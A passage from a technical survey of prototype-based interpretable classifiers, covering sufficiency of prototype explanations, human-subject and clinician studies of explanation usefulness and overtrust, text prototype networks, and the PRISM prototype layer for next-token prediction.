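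Calculating these scores requires images with marked parts, which rules out most medical images and other uses where a check would be valuable. The scores also measure where a prototype matches, which is only indirect evidence of what it matches. A prototype for yellow feathers would fail if it matched the belly in one photograph and the wing in the next, even though a person could easily understand it. A prototype that responded to compression traces would pass if it always found them near the eye. The boxes come from the same enlarged maps that can point to the wrong pixels, and each covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 photograph, enough room for several body parts. These problems make a high score less reliable than a low one.

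### How many scores settle a prediction

The explanations in these papers usually list only the best matches, often ten. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked whether such a list is enough to determine the prediction. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's encoding, such as some of its prototype scores, that guarantees the same predicted class for every image that shares them.

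Their example is a network with five prototypes that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Logit | | 47 | 115 |

The network classifies the first image as "royal", and a one-item explanation would cite the royal's beak and its score of 8. Suppose a second image has the same scores, except for 6 for the emperor's beak and 7 for the emperor's neck patch. The royal's beak is still the best match, so the explanation is the same, but the logits are now 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network classifies the image as "emperor".

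To find a sufficient explanation, Soria and colleagues add scores in descending order. After each addition, they give every unlisted score the value between zero and the lowest listed score that most helps a rival class, then check whether the predicted class still wins. In the penguin example, two scores are enough. With the royal's beak at 8 and the neck patch at 3, every other score is at most 3, and even in the worst case "royal" gets 95 and "emperor" gets 81.

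Real networks need far more scores. On bird photographs, ProtoPNet needed an average of 239 out of about 2,000. The average was 78 for cat and dog breeds and 25 for cars, and only handwritten digits needed fewer than ten (8.8). Misclassified bird images needed 352 scores, compared with 217 for correctly classified ones, and for cars the figures were 141 and 12. Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could be a warning of a doubtful prediction. The gap between the top two logits might give much the same warning with less work, since a narrow lead leaves less room for unknown scores.

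These counts are upper limits because the check allows any combination of unlisted scores, including combinations that no photograph could produce. Geometry rules out some of these, since a patch close to one prototype must be far from any prototype that is far from that one. Soria and colleagues used this in a second kind of explanation, which lists distances between individual patches and prototypes. Guaranteeing the answer took 671 distances on average for correctly classified birds and all 98,000 for misclassified ones.

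Soria, Grastien and colleagues extended the method to networks with other similarity measures in *Beyond L2* (2026). The table shows the average number of scores needed when they add the highest first. The Gaussian network treats each prototype as a bell-shaped distribution instead of a point.

| Network | Birds | Flowers | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 | 257 | 63 |
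| ProtoPool | 67 | – | – |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |

PIP-Net benefits from its non-negative weights, most of which are zero. A variant of the method starts with the prototypes whose weight for the predicted class is non-zero, and this cut PIP-Net's count for cats and dogs from 131 prototypes to 30. ProtoPool's count of 67 is less impressive than it looks, since it is about 30% of a small shared pool. The geometric explanations timed out on birds for both TesNet and the Gaussian network.

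ProtoPNet's average for birds is 239 in one paper and 314 in the other, so the number depends on how a particular network was trained as well as on the design. In either case, a list of ten matches shows their contributions accurately but does not rule out a different answer.

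## What people can learn from prototype explanations

A list of matches can be useful even when it does not determine the prediction, depending on what the reader wants to do with it. One reader may want to judge whether the two pictures in a match look alike, and another may want to work out which class the network chose. In a hospital, the reader mainly needs to notice when the network is wrong. Experiments show that people can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another with the same network.

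### Believing a prediction and checking it

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with about 50 participants each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. On bird photographs, they compared explanations from four methods. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree show prototypes. GradCAM, a post-hoc method, colours the regions that contributed most to a prediction. BagNet, a network, adds up evidence from small regions and displays it as a heat map.

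In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four species and picked the species they thought was right. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that nobody could rely on knowing birds. They also simplified the displays by showing ProtoPNet's matched pictures without the technical details and having participants make only the last two of ProtoTree's decisions themselves.

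The table gives results in per cent. The last column covers only photographs the network had classified correctly, and guessing would score 25% there.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

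Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever kind of explanation they saw. They believed the fewest with ProtoPNet, whose explanations carried some information, since people believed its correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the misplaced belief to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for an answer one has already been given. No group judged predictions without explanations, because the names were hidden and participants would have had no basis for judging. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the explanations from a general tendency to say yes.

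The problem persists in newer methods. *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototypes to an already trained classifier, reports a similar test in which people recognised only 29.4% of the wrong predictions on birds.

The ProtoTree results show that a person can understand a procedure without being able to check its result. Participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple example tree, but they judged ProtoTree's own predictions correctly only 53.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

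Participants also rated how similar the matched pictures looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlation was −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in the other. Kim and colleagues treat a negative value as agreement, presumably because they numbered the matches from most to least similar. Neither value was statistically significant, and they conclude that people and the network judge similarity differently. But the reported p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are consistent with about ten data points, too few to detect even moderate agreement. The evidence of a difference is therefore much weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree.

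People still wanted the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

### Guessing the prediction from scores

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several parts of HIVE's design. Participants gave fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people may interpret differently. HIVE also sorted the prototypes by class and hid their activation values (the similarity scores), so participants did not see the information that the network combines. It marked matches with rectangles, which can cover more of the photograph than the network responded to.

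Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype networks on birds, cars and a set of seven animal groups such as foxes and wolves. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and required them to pass a qualification test first. Participants compared two options and chose one, both or neither, instead of giving ratings. The study marked the strongest response with an outline instead of a rectangle.

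In one experiment, participants judged whether a prototype marked a relevant, identifying part of the subject. In another, they judged whether a prototype and its match showed the same thing. In the last, they saw the ten highest-scoring matches for a photograph, each with a class number and a score as a percentage of the highest score, and guessed which class the network had chosen. The table shows the percentage of prototypes and matches that participants accepted, and the percentage of predictions they guessed correctly.

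| Network | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Predictions guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |

People rejected most of ProtoPNet's matches but guessed 96.0% of its predictions correctly. They could do this without looking at the pictures, by finding the class number that appeared most often and with the highest percentages. The instructions directed them to those numbers. The result shows that ProtoPNet's scoring step is easy to follow, but not that the pictures helped. In ProtoPool, several classes share each prototype, so the display listed three class numbers for each prototype, and people guessed fewer than half of the predictions correctly.

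Davoodi and colleagues also left out every photograph whose prediction would have changed if only the ten best matches counted. For ProtoPool on birds, only 12% of predictions stayed the same when only ten prototypes were used. The results in the last column therefore apply to the predictions that are easiest to explain with a short list. Even for these, the test only checked that the prediction held without the remaining scores, whereas Soria and colleagues required it to hold whatever values those scores took.

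Acceptance of matches stayed low even with simpler choices and tighter outlines, so the problem HIVE reported is harder to blame on the study design. The exact percentages are less reliable, because people saw two matches side by side and a poor one may have made the other look better.

A network can also be accurate when its matches are unconvincing. On the animal groups, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with a single prototype per class, although the prototypes looked very little like the image regions they matched.

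### Guessing the prediction from pictures

Ma and colleagues tested whether people could guess the network's prediction without seeing any numbers. They picked ten bird photographs at random and found the network's two most probable species for each. Participants saw the strongest prototypes for both species and chose the species they thought the network had predicted. One survey used ProtoPNet, which shows a single picture per prototype, and the other used the team's own method, ProtoConcepts, which shows several. Each survey had 49 usable responses from Mechanical Turk.

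Participants who saw several pictures chose correctly 62.1% of the time. Those who saw ProtoPNet's single pictures chose correctly 51.5% of the time, which is not distinguishable from guessing (p = 0.29). The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the test accounts only for variation between people. The study used just ten photographs, and a different selection might have given a larger or smaller difference.

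People guessed ProtoPNet's output correctly 51.5% of the time here, compared with 96.0% in the experiment by Davoodi and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from the harder choice, since the network's two highest-scoring species often look alike. Most of it probably arises because Ma and colleagues withheld the class numbers and scores. The 54.5% measured by Kim and colleagues fits this explanation, since it is close to the 50% someone would score by ruling out two of four species and guessing between the others.

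ProtoConcepts makes the pictures more informative, but people still got almost four in ten answers wrong. *InfoDisent* (2024), a prototype method that also works on the everyday objects in ImageNet, reports similar performance on the same kind of task. Neither result shows that people can recognise a wrong prediction, since someone could guess the network's choice without knowing whether it was right.

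### What online participants can show

Participants recruited online can judge whether two pictures look alike to a non-expert and whether a display is understandable. They are also cheap to recruit. One of the GradCAM studies in HIVE cost $70.

Results from these participants can't show what an expert would do with the same explanation. A birdwatcher knows which markings separate two sparrows, can notice when a match relies on the wrong marking, and has an opinion about the species before seeing the network's answer. The online participants had only the explanation to judge by, and the ProtoPNet studies took them less than 14 minutes on average. Kim and colleagues describe their setup as far from real use and recommend tests with experts.

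Expertise does not necessarily protect against trusting a model too much. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports separate studies of experts and lay people using models that base their predictions on features people have named. Experts who could not correct those features agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Lay people agreed with the model less often than its accuracy warranted until they could correct the features. The two studies may have differed in other ways, but their results suggest that trust measured in one group may not carry over to the other.

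### Clinicians with and without prototypes

In medicine, the most impressive result comes from recordings of brain activity (EEG). In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) asked eight medical professionals, none of them EEG specialists, to sort 100 recordings into six categories. Their average accuracy was 47% unaided and 71% when they also saw a similar prototype recording and a bar chart of the model's predicted probabilities. Because nobody saw the probabilities alone, the study can't show whether the prototype helped.

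Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separated the effect of seeing a model's estimate from the effect of seeing its prototypes. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first without AI, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and the matching prototypes. The model was a ProtoPNet adapted to choose among 13 age ranges.

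| Stage | Average error (days) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 23.5 |
| Model's estimate | 15.7 |
| Estimate and prototypes | 14.3 |

The estimate alone brought most of the improvement. Adding prototypes brought a further change of 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.6), and practice may explain some of it because everyone went through the stages in the same order. Results also varied widely between clinicians. Six improved when they saw prototypes, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Those who later called the explanations helpful tended to have improved, but nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit. One clinician complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

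Nicolson and colleagues measured how far the clinicians followed the model with a quantity called the weight of advice:

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

The score measures how far clinicians move toward the model's estimate, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. A clinician who moves from 30 weeks to 24 when the model's estimate is 20 scores 0.6. The average was 0.65 with the estimate alone and 0.71 with prototypes, again not a significant change. The clinicians did not report more trust either, though they became slightly more confident in their own answers.

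The clinicians would have done better on average by copying the model, whose average error was 9.4 days. With prototypes, they failed to follow the model when its estimate was better than theirs more than twice as often as they followed it when its estimate was worse. The task was unusual for them, because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with Proto-Caps, a network that rates lung nodules for signs of cancer. Proto-Caps scores features that radiologists use, such as roundness and sharpness of the edge, and illustrates each score with a prototype from the training data. Six radiologists assessed 36 nodules. They saw only the model's prediction for a third of the nodules, the prediction and feature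 scores for another third, and the prediction, scores and prototypes for the rest. The model was wrong in half of the cases in each group.

When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, the scores alone made little difference, but adding prototypes lowered accuracy. The radiologists also tended to be more confident in wrong predictions when they saw more explanation. This is more direct evidence of overtrust than HIVE provides, because the study includes predictions without explanations. The evidence is still weak, because the study had only six radiologists and six wrong predictions per condition, and they saw single flat images instead of the three-dimensional scans they normally use.

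Even so, half of them said the prototypes had helped them assess the nodules. Proto-Caps was right about 93% of the time in earlier tests, so in ordinary use the benefit on correct predictions could outweigh the harm on wrong ones. But the harm would occur when the model is wrong, which is when the patient most needs the radiologist to disagree with it.

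## Prototypes in text classifiers

Text prototypes are easy to show, because a person can read a training sentence without a decoder, heat map or box, but it is hard to choose how much text to compare. ProtoPNet takes its image patches from a fixed grid, and one patch often covers something recognisable, such as a bird's head. Text has no such grid. A single word like "service" is little evidence of whether a restaurant review is positive, while the whole review may mix praise for the food with criticism of the waiter.

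### A whole text as the unit

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, introduced ProSeNet, which compares whole texts. Its encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates a vector after each word. The final vector e stands for the entire text, and its similarity to a prototype p is

s = exp(−‖e − p‖²)

The similarity score is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. For each class, the model computes a weighted sum of these scores, using non-negative weights. It projects its prototypes onto the training texts every four passes through the data.

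For example, the network labels the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" negative. The closest prototype, "good food but worst service", has a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1 towards "negative", so it contributes 0.69 × 2.1 = 1.45. Another prototype, "service is really slow", contributes 0.30 × 1.1 = 0.33.

ProSeNet can also shorten its prototypes. It deletes words from training texts one at a time, encodes the shortened versions, and replaces the prototype with the closest encoding it finds. On restaurant reviews, this reduced the average prototype length from 20.1 words to 15.1 without significantly changing accuracy. The prototype's vector is then computed from the remaining words alone. In ProtoPNet, pixels outside the crop can also affect the prototype's vector, because the encoder processes the whole photograph before the crop is made.

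ProSeNet classified reviews as positive or negative with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for an LSTM without prototypes. However, Ming and colleagues used only reviews of fewer than 25 words.

### One prototype per sentence

Hong, Baek and Wang (2020) argue in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* that a reader can't easily see why two long reviews are similar when each may cover several things, such as the wait, the food and a rude waiter. Their network, ProtoryNet, compares sentences instead of whole reviews. It encodes each sentence separately and keeps only the prototype most similar to it. A review of four sentences becomes a sequence of four prototypes with their similarity scores, and an LSTM reads this sequence to make the prediction. The order of the sentences can therefore affect the prediction, as when a complaint at the end outweighs earlier praise.

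The drawback is that the prediction is no longer a sum of contributions, so a reader can check which prototype each sentence matched but not how the LSTM combined them. Hong and colleagues give each prototype a sentiment score by running it through the network as if it were a complete review, but the prototype may have a different influence in the middle of a longer review.

ProtoryNet needs few prototypes. Hong and colleagues started with 200, removed those that were rarely the closest match, and kept about 20 or fewer without losing accuracy. In the model for Amazon product reviews, 92 of the 200 prototypes matched no validation sentences, and one matched more than 40% of them. A prototype that matches so many sentences is unlikely to be a specific explanation for any of them.

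Across six collections of reviews, a version of ProtoryNet that adjusted its sentence encoder during training was on average 1.9 percentage points less accurate than DistilBERT, a compact transformer without prototypes. With a frozen encoder, ProtoryNet was still more accurate than ProSeNet on five collections, but on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes its accuracy was 77.1%, compared with ProSeNet's 86.9%. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reviews, most of which have fewer than 25 words. But ProtoryNet reached 88.1% on the same reviews when its encoder was adjusted, so length can't be the whole explanation.

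### Prototypes on pretrained transformers

Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, built Proto-Trex on pretrained transformers. One version represents the whole input as a single vector. The other uses one vector per word and compares small groups of words, which need not be adjacent, with each prototype. A 20-word sentence contains 4,845 possible groups of four, so the network has to narrow them down. Friedrich and colleagues tried a sliding window and an attention layer meant to select the most important words, but the attention layer tended to pick punctuation and words like "the", and it was less accurate.

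The sentence version uses projection, which was found unsuitable for the word version. In the word version, the nearest training words only label a prototype and don't change its learned vector.

Proto-Trex used just ten prototypes, and its effect on accuracy varied widely. With SBERT, a sentence encoder, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.6% on restaurant reviews and from 84.4% to 73.2% on toxic comments. With GPT-2 and word prototypes, it rose from 93.8% to 95.3% on the restaurant reviews. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the strongest prototype for each film review, the GPT-2 version's accuracy dropped from 84.6% to 49.9%, about chance level, so its decisions depended on that prototype. An interactive version lets users replace prototypes they dislike.

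In *ProtoTEx*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) looked for propaganda in sentences from news articles. Their prototypes are tensors (arrays of numbers) in the space where BART, a pretrained transformer, encodes its inputs. The network passes the distances between the encoded input and the prototypes to a linear layer, as in the digit network of Li and colleagues. Training pulls prototypes and encoded texts together but does not then project the prototypes onto encoded texts. The explanation shows the training texts nearest to the most influential prototypes.

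Ordinary sentences have little in common except the absence of propaganda, so ProtoTEx gives them a single prototype and uses the other 19 for propaganda. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.75, the same as BART without prototypes. Without normalising the distances, the score was 0.69 and the explanations were much more repetitive. The five nearest texts to each of the 20 prototypes included only 17 different texts in total, compared with 88 after normalisation.

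Das and colleagues also tested the explanations on people, who recognised propaganda correctly 59% of the time without help. When they saw the model's prediction and its example texts, they were right 84% of the time if the model was right. If the model was wrong, the help made them less accurate, as it had with the radiologists, and they were right only 26% of the time.

### How proto-lm classifies a text

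Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, use one vector per text but let the network decide how much each token counts towards it. A pretrained transformer first computes a vector hₜ for every token t. A small attention layer with learned parameters A, b and w then gives each token a score and turns the scores into weights:

νₜ = w · tanh(Ahₜ + b)

αₜ = exp(νₜ) / Σᵤ exp(νᵤ)

The text's encoding is the weighted sum S = Σₜ αₜhₜ. For example, if the words of "a superb film" had scores of 0, 2 and 0, "superb" would get a weight of 0.79 and the others 0.11 each.

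The prototype layer inverts the distance from S to each prototype to get a similarity. Each class has the same number of prototypes. A linear head, with the same initial weights as in ProtoPNet, then computes a weighted sum of the similarities for each class, and softmax converts these sums into class probabilities.

Training combines cross-entropy with two other loss terms. One pulls a text and the K most distant prototypes of its own class together, and the other pushes the text away from the K nearest prototypes of other classes. As K grows, the first term pulls on more prototypes at once, and more of them end up with the same nearest training text.

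To display a prototype pⱼ, proto-lm searches the training texts of the same class:

text of pⱼ ← the text whose encoding S minimises ‖S − pⱼ‖²

Xie and colleagues call this step projection, but it only assigns a text to each prototype and leaves the learned vector unchanged. An appendix reports the distances between the prototypes and their assigned texts, which would be zero if the step had replaced the vectors with those of the texts. The similarity score therefore compares the input with the learned vector, and the input's similarity to the displayed text may be somewhat different.

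The table shows the percentage accuracy of proto-lm (2023), then that of the same transformer with an ordinary classification head. In SST-2 the model decides whether a film review is positive, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in MNLI and RTE whether one statement follows from another.

| Transformer | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.6 / 93.2 | 90.5 / 90.2 | 84.0 / 84.6 | 68.1 / 66.4 |
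| BERT-large | 95.2 / 94.9 | 92.4 / 92.7 | 86.3 / 86.7 | 76.2 / 70.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.0 / 93.6 | 92.2 / 92.5 | 86.9 / 87.2 | 84.2 / 78.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 96.5 / 96.4 | 94.6 / 94.7 | 90.1 / 90.2 | 88.6 / 86.6 |
| BART-large | 97.0 / 96.6 | 94.2 / 94.9 | 89.3 / 90.2 | 89.2 / 87.0 |

The largest loss is 0.9 points. The gains on RTE are less certain, because Xie and colleagues tuned proto-lm for each task but took most of the baseline figures from earlier papers.

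Proto-lm uses many prototypes. With RoBERTa-large, accuracy generally rose with the number of prototypes up to about 1,000, close to the 1,024 dimensions of the encoder's vectors. Xie and colleagues suggest that prototypes beyond that point capture nothing new. But the distances from an input to 1,000 prototypes determine most of its 1,024-dimensional vector, so at that size the prototype layer may work more like a change of coordinates than a comparison with a few typical cases.

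People correctly guessed 90.0% of proto-lm's decisions on film reviews when they saw the five closest matches. This test has the same weakness as the one by Davoodi and colleagues, in which participants could count class numbers. The sample questionnaire labels each matched review with its sentiment, and all five are positive, so a participant could guess the decision without reading the reviews.

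### When the displayed word is not what matched

Proto-lm highlights the words with the largest attention weights, but these weights apply to vectors that the transformer has already computed from the whole text. In "the food was not good", the vector for "good" can include information about "not". That vector might then lie close to a prototype for bad food, and the explanation would highlight "good" as the reason for a negative label. Madsen and colleagues gave the same warning about attention in recurrent networks. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge the problem in Proto-Trex, where the vectors in a small window contain information from the entire sentence that the explanation can't easily display.

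Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, accept that the encoder mixes the words and test which ones matter by deleting them. Their network encodes the whole sentence and uses projection, so each prototype really does equal a training sentence. It compares an input u with a prototype v using a weighted cosine similarity:

s = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢvᵢ / (√(Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ²) √(Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ²))

The weights wᵢ cannot be negative, and they let the network ignore parts of a general-purpose encoding that are irrelevant to the task. With BERT, they raised accuracy on news topics from 78.7% to 86.1%.

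To explain a match, the method repeatedly removes the input word whose removal most lowers the similarity to the prototype. After ten removals, it highlights the smallest set of words that accounts for 75% of the total drop in similarity. It does the same for the prototype, so the words it highlights in a prototype can differ from one input to another.

On film reviews, deleting the highlighted words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.9 percentage points, and keeping only those words lowered it by 2.6. For an older network that selects its own key words, the figures were 19.1 and 5.8. Deletion provides better evidence than attention weights because it measures the effect of removing a word. The test somewhat favours the method, since both delete words. The explanation is also post-hoc, and it is slow because every deletion requires another run of the encoder.

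*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) instead prevents most of the mixing. It splits a text into short runs of words, often five, and encodes each run separately. Comparing the runs with each prototype gives a series of similarities along the text. A small network fits bell curves to this series and uses the centre and width of the most heavily weighted curve to select a span of words. The encoder then processes that span alone, and the span's similarity to the prototype feeds a logistic regression. The vector compared with the prototype therefore encodes only the words shown to the reader, although the rest of the text influences which span the network selects.

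The prototypes are less exact than the spans. During training, ProtoLens moves each prototype towards the average of its three nearest candidate sentences, so it may not exactly match any of them.

A short span can also be ambiguous out of context. In one negative film review, the network matched "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype for frustration, but the phrase alone could just as well be praise.

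ProtoLens had the highest accuracy on all seven datasets in Wei and Zhu's comparison, but the baselines were weak. The comparison used ProtoryNet's results with a frozen encoder. With a fine-tuned encoder, ProtoryNet had reached 91.4% on IMDB film reviews, above ProtoLens's 90.3%. In Hong and colleagues' results, DistilBERT also scored higher than ProtoLens on all five review datasets that the two papers share.

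### Why these designs stop at classification

Wei and Zhu tested ProtoLens only on classification and expect that tasks such as translation may require major changes to the design. Other recent work is also limited to classification. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) assigns several labels to one text, for example when a review praises the view and complains about the staff. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) applies prototypes to large language models, but only by training a separate network to imitate their classifications. The network's classifications matched the language model's 89.6% of the time on average, so in about one case in ten the network explains an answer that the language model did not give.

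In most of these classifiers, each prototype supports one of a few labels, but a language model has to score its whole vocabulary at every position. With 500 prototypes per class, as in some proto-lm experiments, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 25 million prototypes. Sharing prototypes between tokens would reduce that number, but Ley and colleagues still consider a separate weight from every prototype to every token too resource-intensive.

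Treating each token as a class would also make the training loss terms conflict. Suppose the training data contain both "she poured a cup of tea" and "she poured a cup of coffee". The words before the last one are identical, so the transformer computes the same hidden state for both. Training on the tea example would move this state towards the prototypes for "tea" and away from those for "coffee", and training on the coffee example would do the reverse. Film reviews rarely cause this conflict, because the same review seldom appears with opposite labels.

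A sentiment classifier can encode short spans separately, because a phrase like "highly entertaining flick" is praise in almost any review. But a language model often needs earlier text to predict the next word. The name that follows "she handed the letter to", for example, depends on who appeared earlier in the story. A language model's prototypes therefore have to be compared with hidden states that include the context, even though this makes it harder to tell which words produced a match.

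## How a prototype layer predicts the next token

An ordinary language model already predicts by a kind of comparison. As *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out, it scores each token by the inner product of the current hidden state with that token's vector. These vectors are the rows of the output head W, and nothing ties them to particular training examples, so a prototype layer has to supply that tie. Text classifiers such as proto-lm did so with a weight between every prototype and every class, which requires a very large number of weights when the classes are a whole vocabulary.

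### A weight for every prototype and token

If all tokens share one set of prototypes, a direct copy of ProtoPNet's last layer needs a matrix M with a row for each of the V tokens and a column for each of the K prototypes. The table compares the size of M with the size of the prototypes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and hidden states of 1,600 numbers.

| Prototypes K | Weights in M | Numbers in the prototypes |
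|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 million | 3.2 million |
| 16,384 | 819 million | 26.2 million |

The second row matches PRISM's largest model. That model has 1.56 billion weights without its prototypes, and M would increase that number by more than half. Only the columns of active prototypes matter at any one position, which could save computation, but the model would still have to store and train all of M.

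PRISM does not use M. Its prototypes lie in the same space as the hidden states, so the existing output head can turn them into token scores. The product Wp is the logit signature of prototype p, a list of one score per token. The only new weights are the prototypes, which add 26.2 million parameters, or 1.7%, to the largest model.

The design first appeared in *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), an article from the company Guide Labs published seven months before the main paper by Ley and colleagues. *PRISM* calls the design functionally equivalent to a ProtoPNet-style layer with M = WP, where P is the matrix whose columns are the prototypes. The equivalence holds in only one direction, because most matrices M do not correspond to any PRISM layer. Every signature is a combination of the 1,600 columns of W, so WP has a rank of at most 1,600, while an unconstrained matrix of the same size could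 have a rank of 16,384.

The restriction also prevents training from adjusting one entry of a signature by itself. ProtoPNet's final step pushed most of the weights between a prototype and other classes to zero, but in PRISM each prototype gives a positive or negative score to almost every token in the vocabulary.

However, sharing W may make training easier. Ley and Adebayo compared the two designs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The version with a free matrix took up to three times as long to reach the same perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

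### From hidden state to logits

PRISM leaves the transformer's other layers unchanged and works on the final hidden state z at each text position. It starts by computing the cosine similarity between z and every prototype:

cᵢ = z·pᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖pᵢ‖)

This number lies between −1 and 1. The layer keeps the k largest positive values and sets the rest to zero. The values that remain are the activations αᵢ. PRISM's largest model keeps 32 of its 16,384 prototypes active at each position. Ley and Adebayo also allow a learned scale that multiplies all the cosines, but this description omits it.

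The layer then uses the activations to rebuild the hidden state from the active prototypes:

ẑ = Σ αᵢpᵢ

The activations need not sum to one, so this reconstruction is a weighted sum and not an average. Whatever it gets wrong goes into the residual:

r = z − ẑ

Finally, the layer adds the two parts together and applies the output head:

ℓ = W(ẑ + r) = Wr + Σ αᵢ(Wpᵢ)

The right-hand side is PRISM's explanation of a prediction. Each token's logit is the sum of one contribution from every active prototype and one from the residual. Each prototype contributes its activation multiplied by the token's entry in that prototype's signature.

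Researchers often decompose a trained model's internal vectors in a similar way with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned vectors. A sparse autoencoder usually has separate weights to determine how strongly each learned vector counts, whereas PRISM uses the same prototype for the comparison and the reconstruction. Apart from the competition for the k places, a prototype's activation therefore depends only on its own similarity to z, regardless of what the other prototypes contribute.

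### When prototypes overlap

A small example shows the consequence. Let the hidden state be z = (3, 4), let the prototypes be (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 4), and let k = 2. All these vectors have length 5, so the cosines are 15/25, 20/25 and 25/25, or 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The layer keeps the last two prototypes and computes

ẑ = 1 × (3, 4) + 0.8 × (0, 5) = (3, 8)

r = (3, 4) − (3, 8) = (0, −4)

The prototype (3, 4) alone would have reproduced z perfectly. The other two together would also have done so without it, since 0.6 × (5, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 5) = (3, 4). But (3, 4) and (0, 5) point partly in the same direction, so the sum includes what they share twice, and the residual has to subtract the excess.

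An invented vocabulary of three tokens illustrates the effect on predictions. The tokens' rows in W are (1, 0) for "tea", (0, 1) for "coffee" and (1, −1) for "sand". The table shows what each part adds to the logits.

| Part | "tea" | "coffee" | "sand" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (3, 4), activation 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Prototype (0, 5), activation 0.8 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Residual | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Logit | 3 | 4 | −1 |

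Softmax gives "coffee" a probability of 73% and "tea" 27%. Adding up the prototypes without the residual would give logits of 3, 8 and −5, which would wrongly suggest that the model gives "coffee" a probability of 99%.

The prototype (0, 5) also lowers the logit of "sand" by 4, although its activation is positive. Ley and Adebayo describe PRISM's reasoning as non-negative because it relies on "this looks like that" and never on "this does not look like that". This is true of the activations, since a prototype that points away from z contributes nothing. But an active prototype can still lower a token's logit, because resembling one kind of context can be evidence against the words that rarely follow it.

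A prototype can raise a token's logit and still make that token less likely, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, a prototype that adds 1 to the logit for "tea" and 3 to the logit for "coffee" makes "tea" less likely relative to "coffee". To find out why the model gave one token a higher probability than another, a reader has to compare the contributions to both.

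### Four training losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. With n text positions in a batch, and with cₜᵢ as the cosine similarity between the hidden state at position t and prototype i, they are

L_CE = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

L_RES = (1/n) Σₜ ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖²

L_R1 = −(1/K) Σᵢ maxₜ cₜᵢ

L_R2 = −(1/n) Σₜ maxᵢ cₜᵢ

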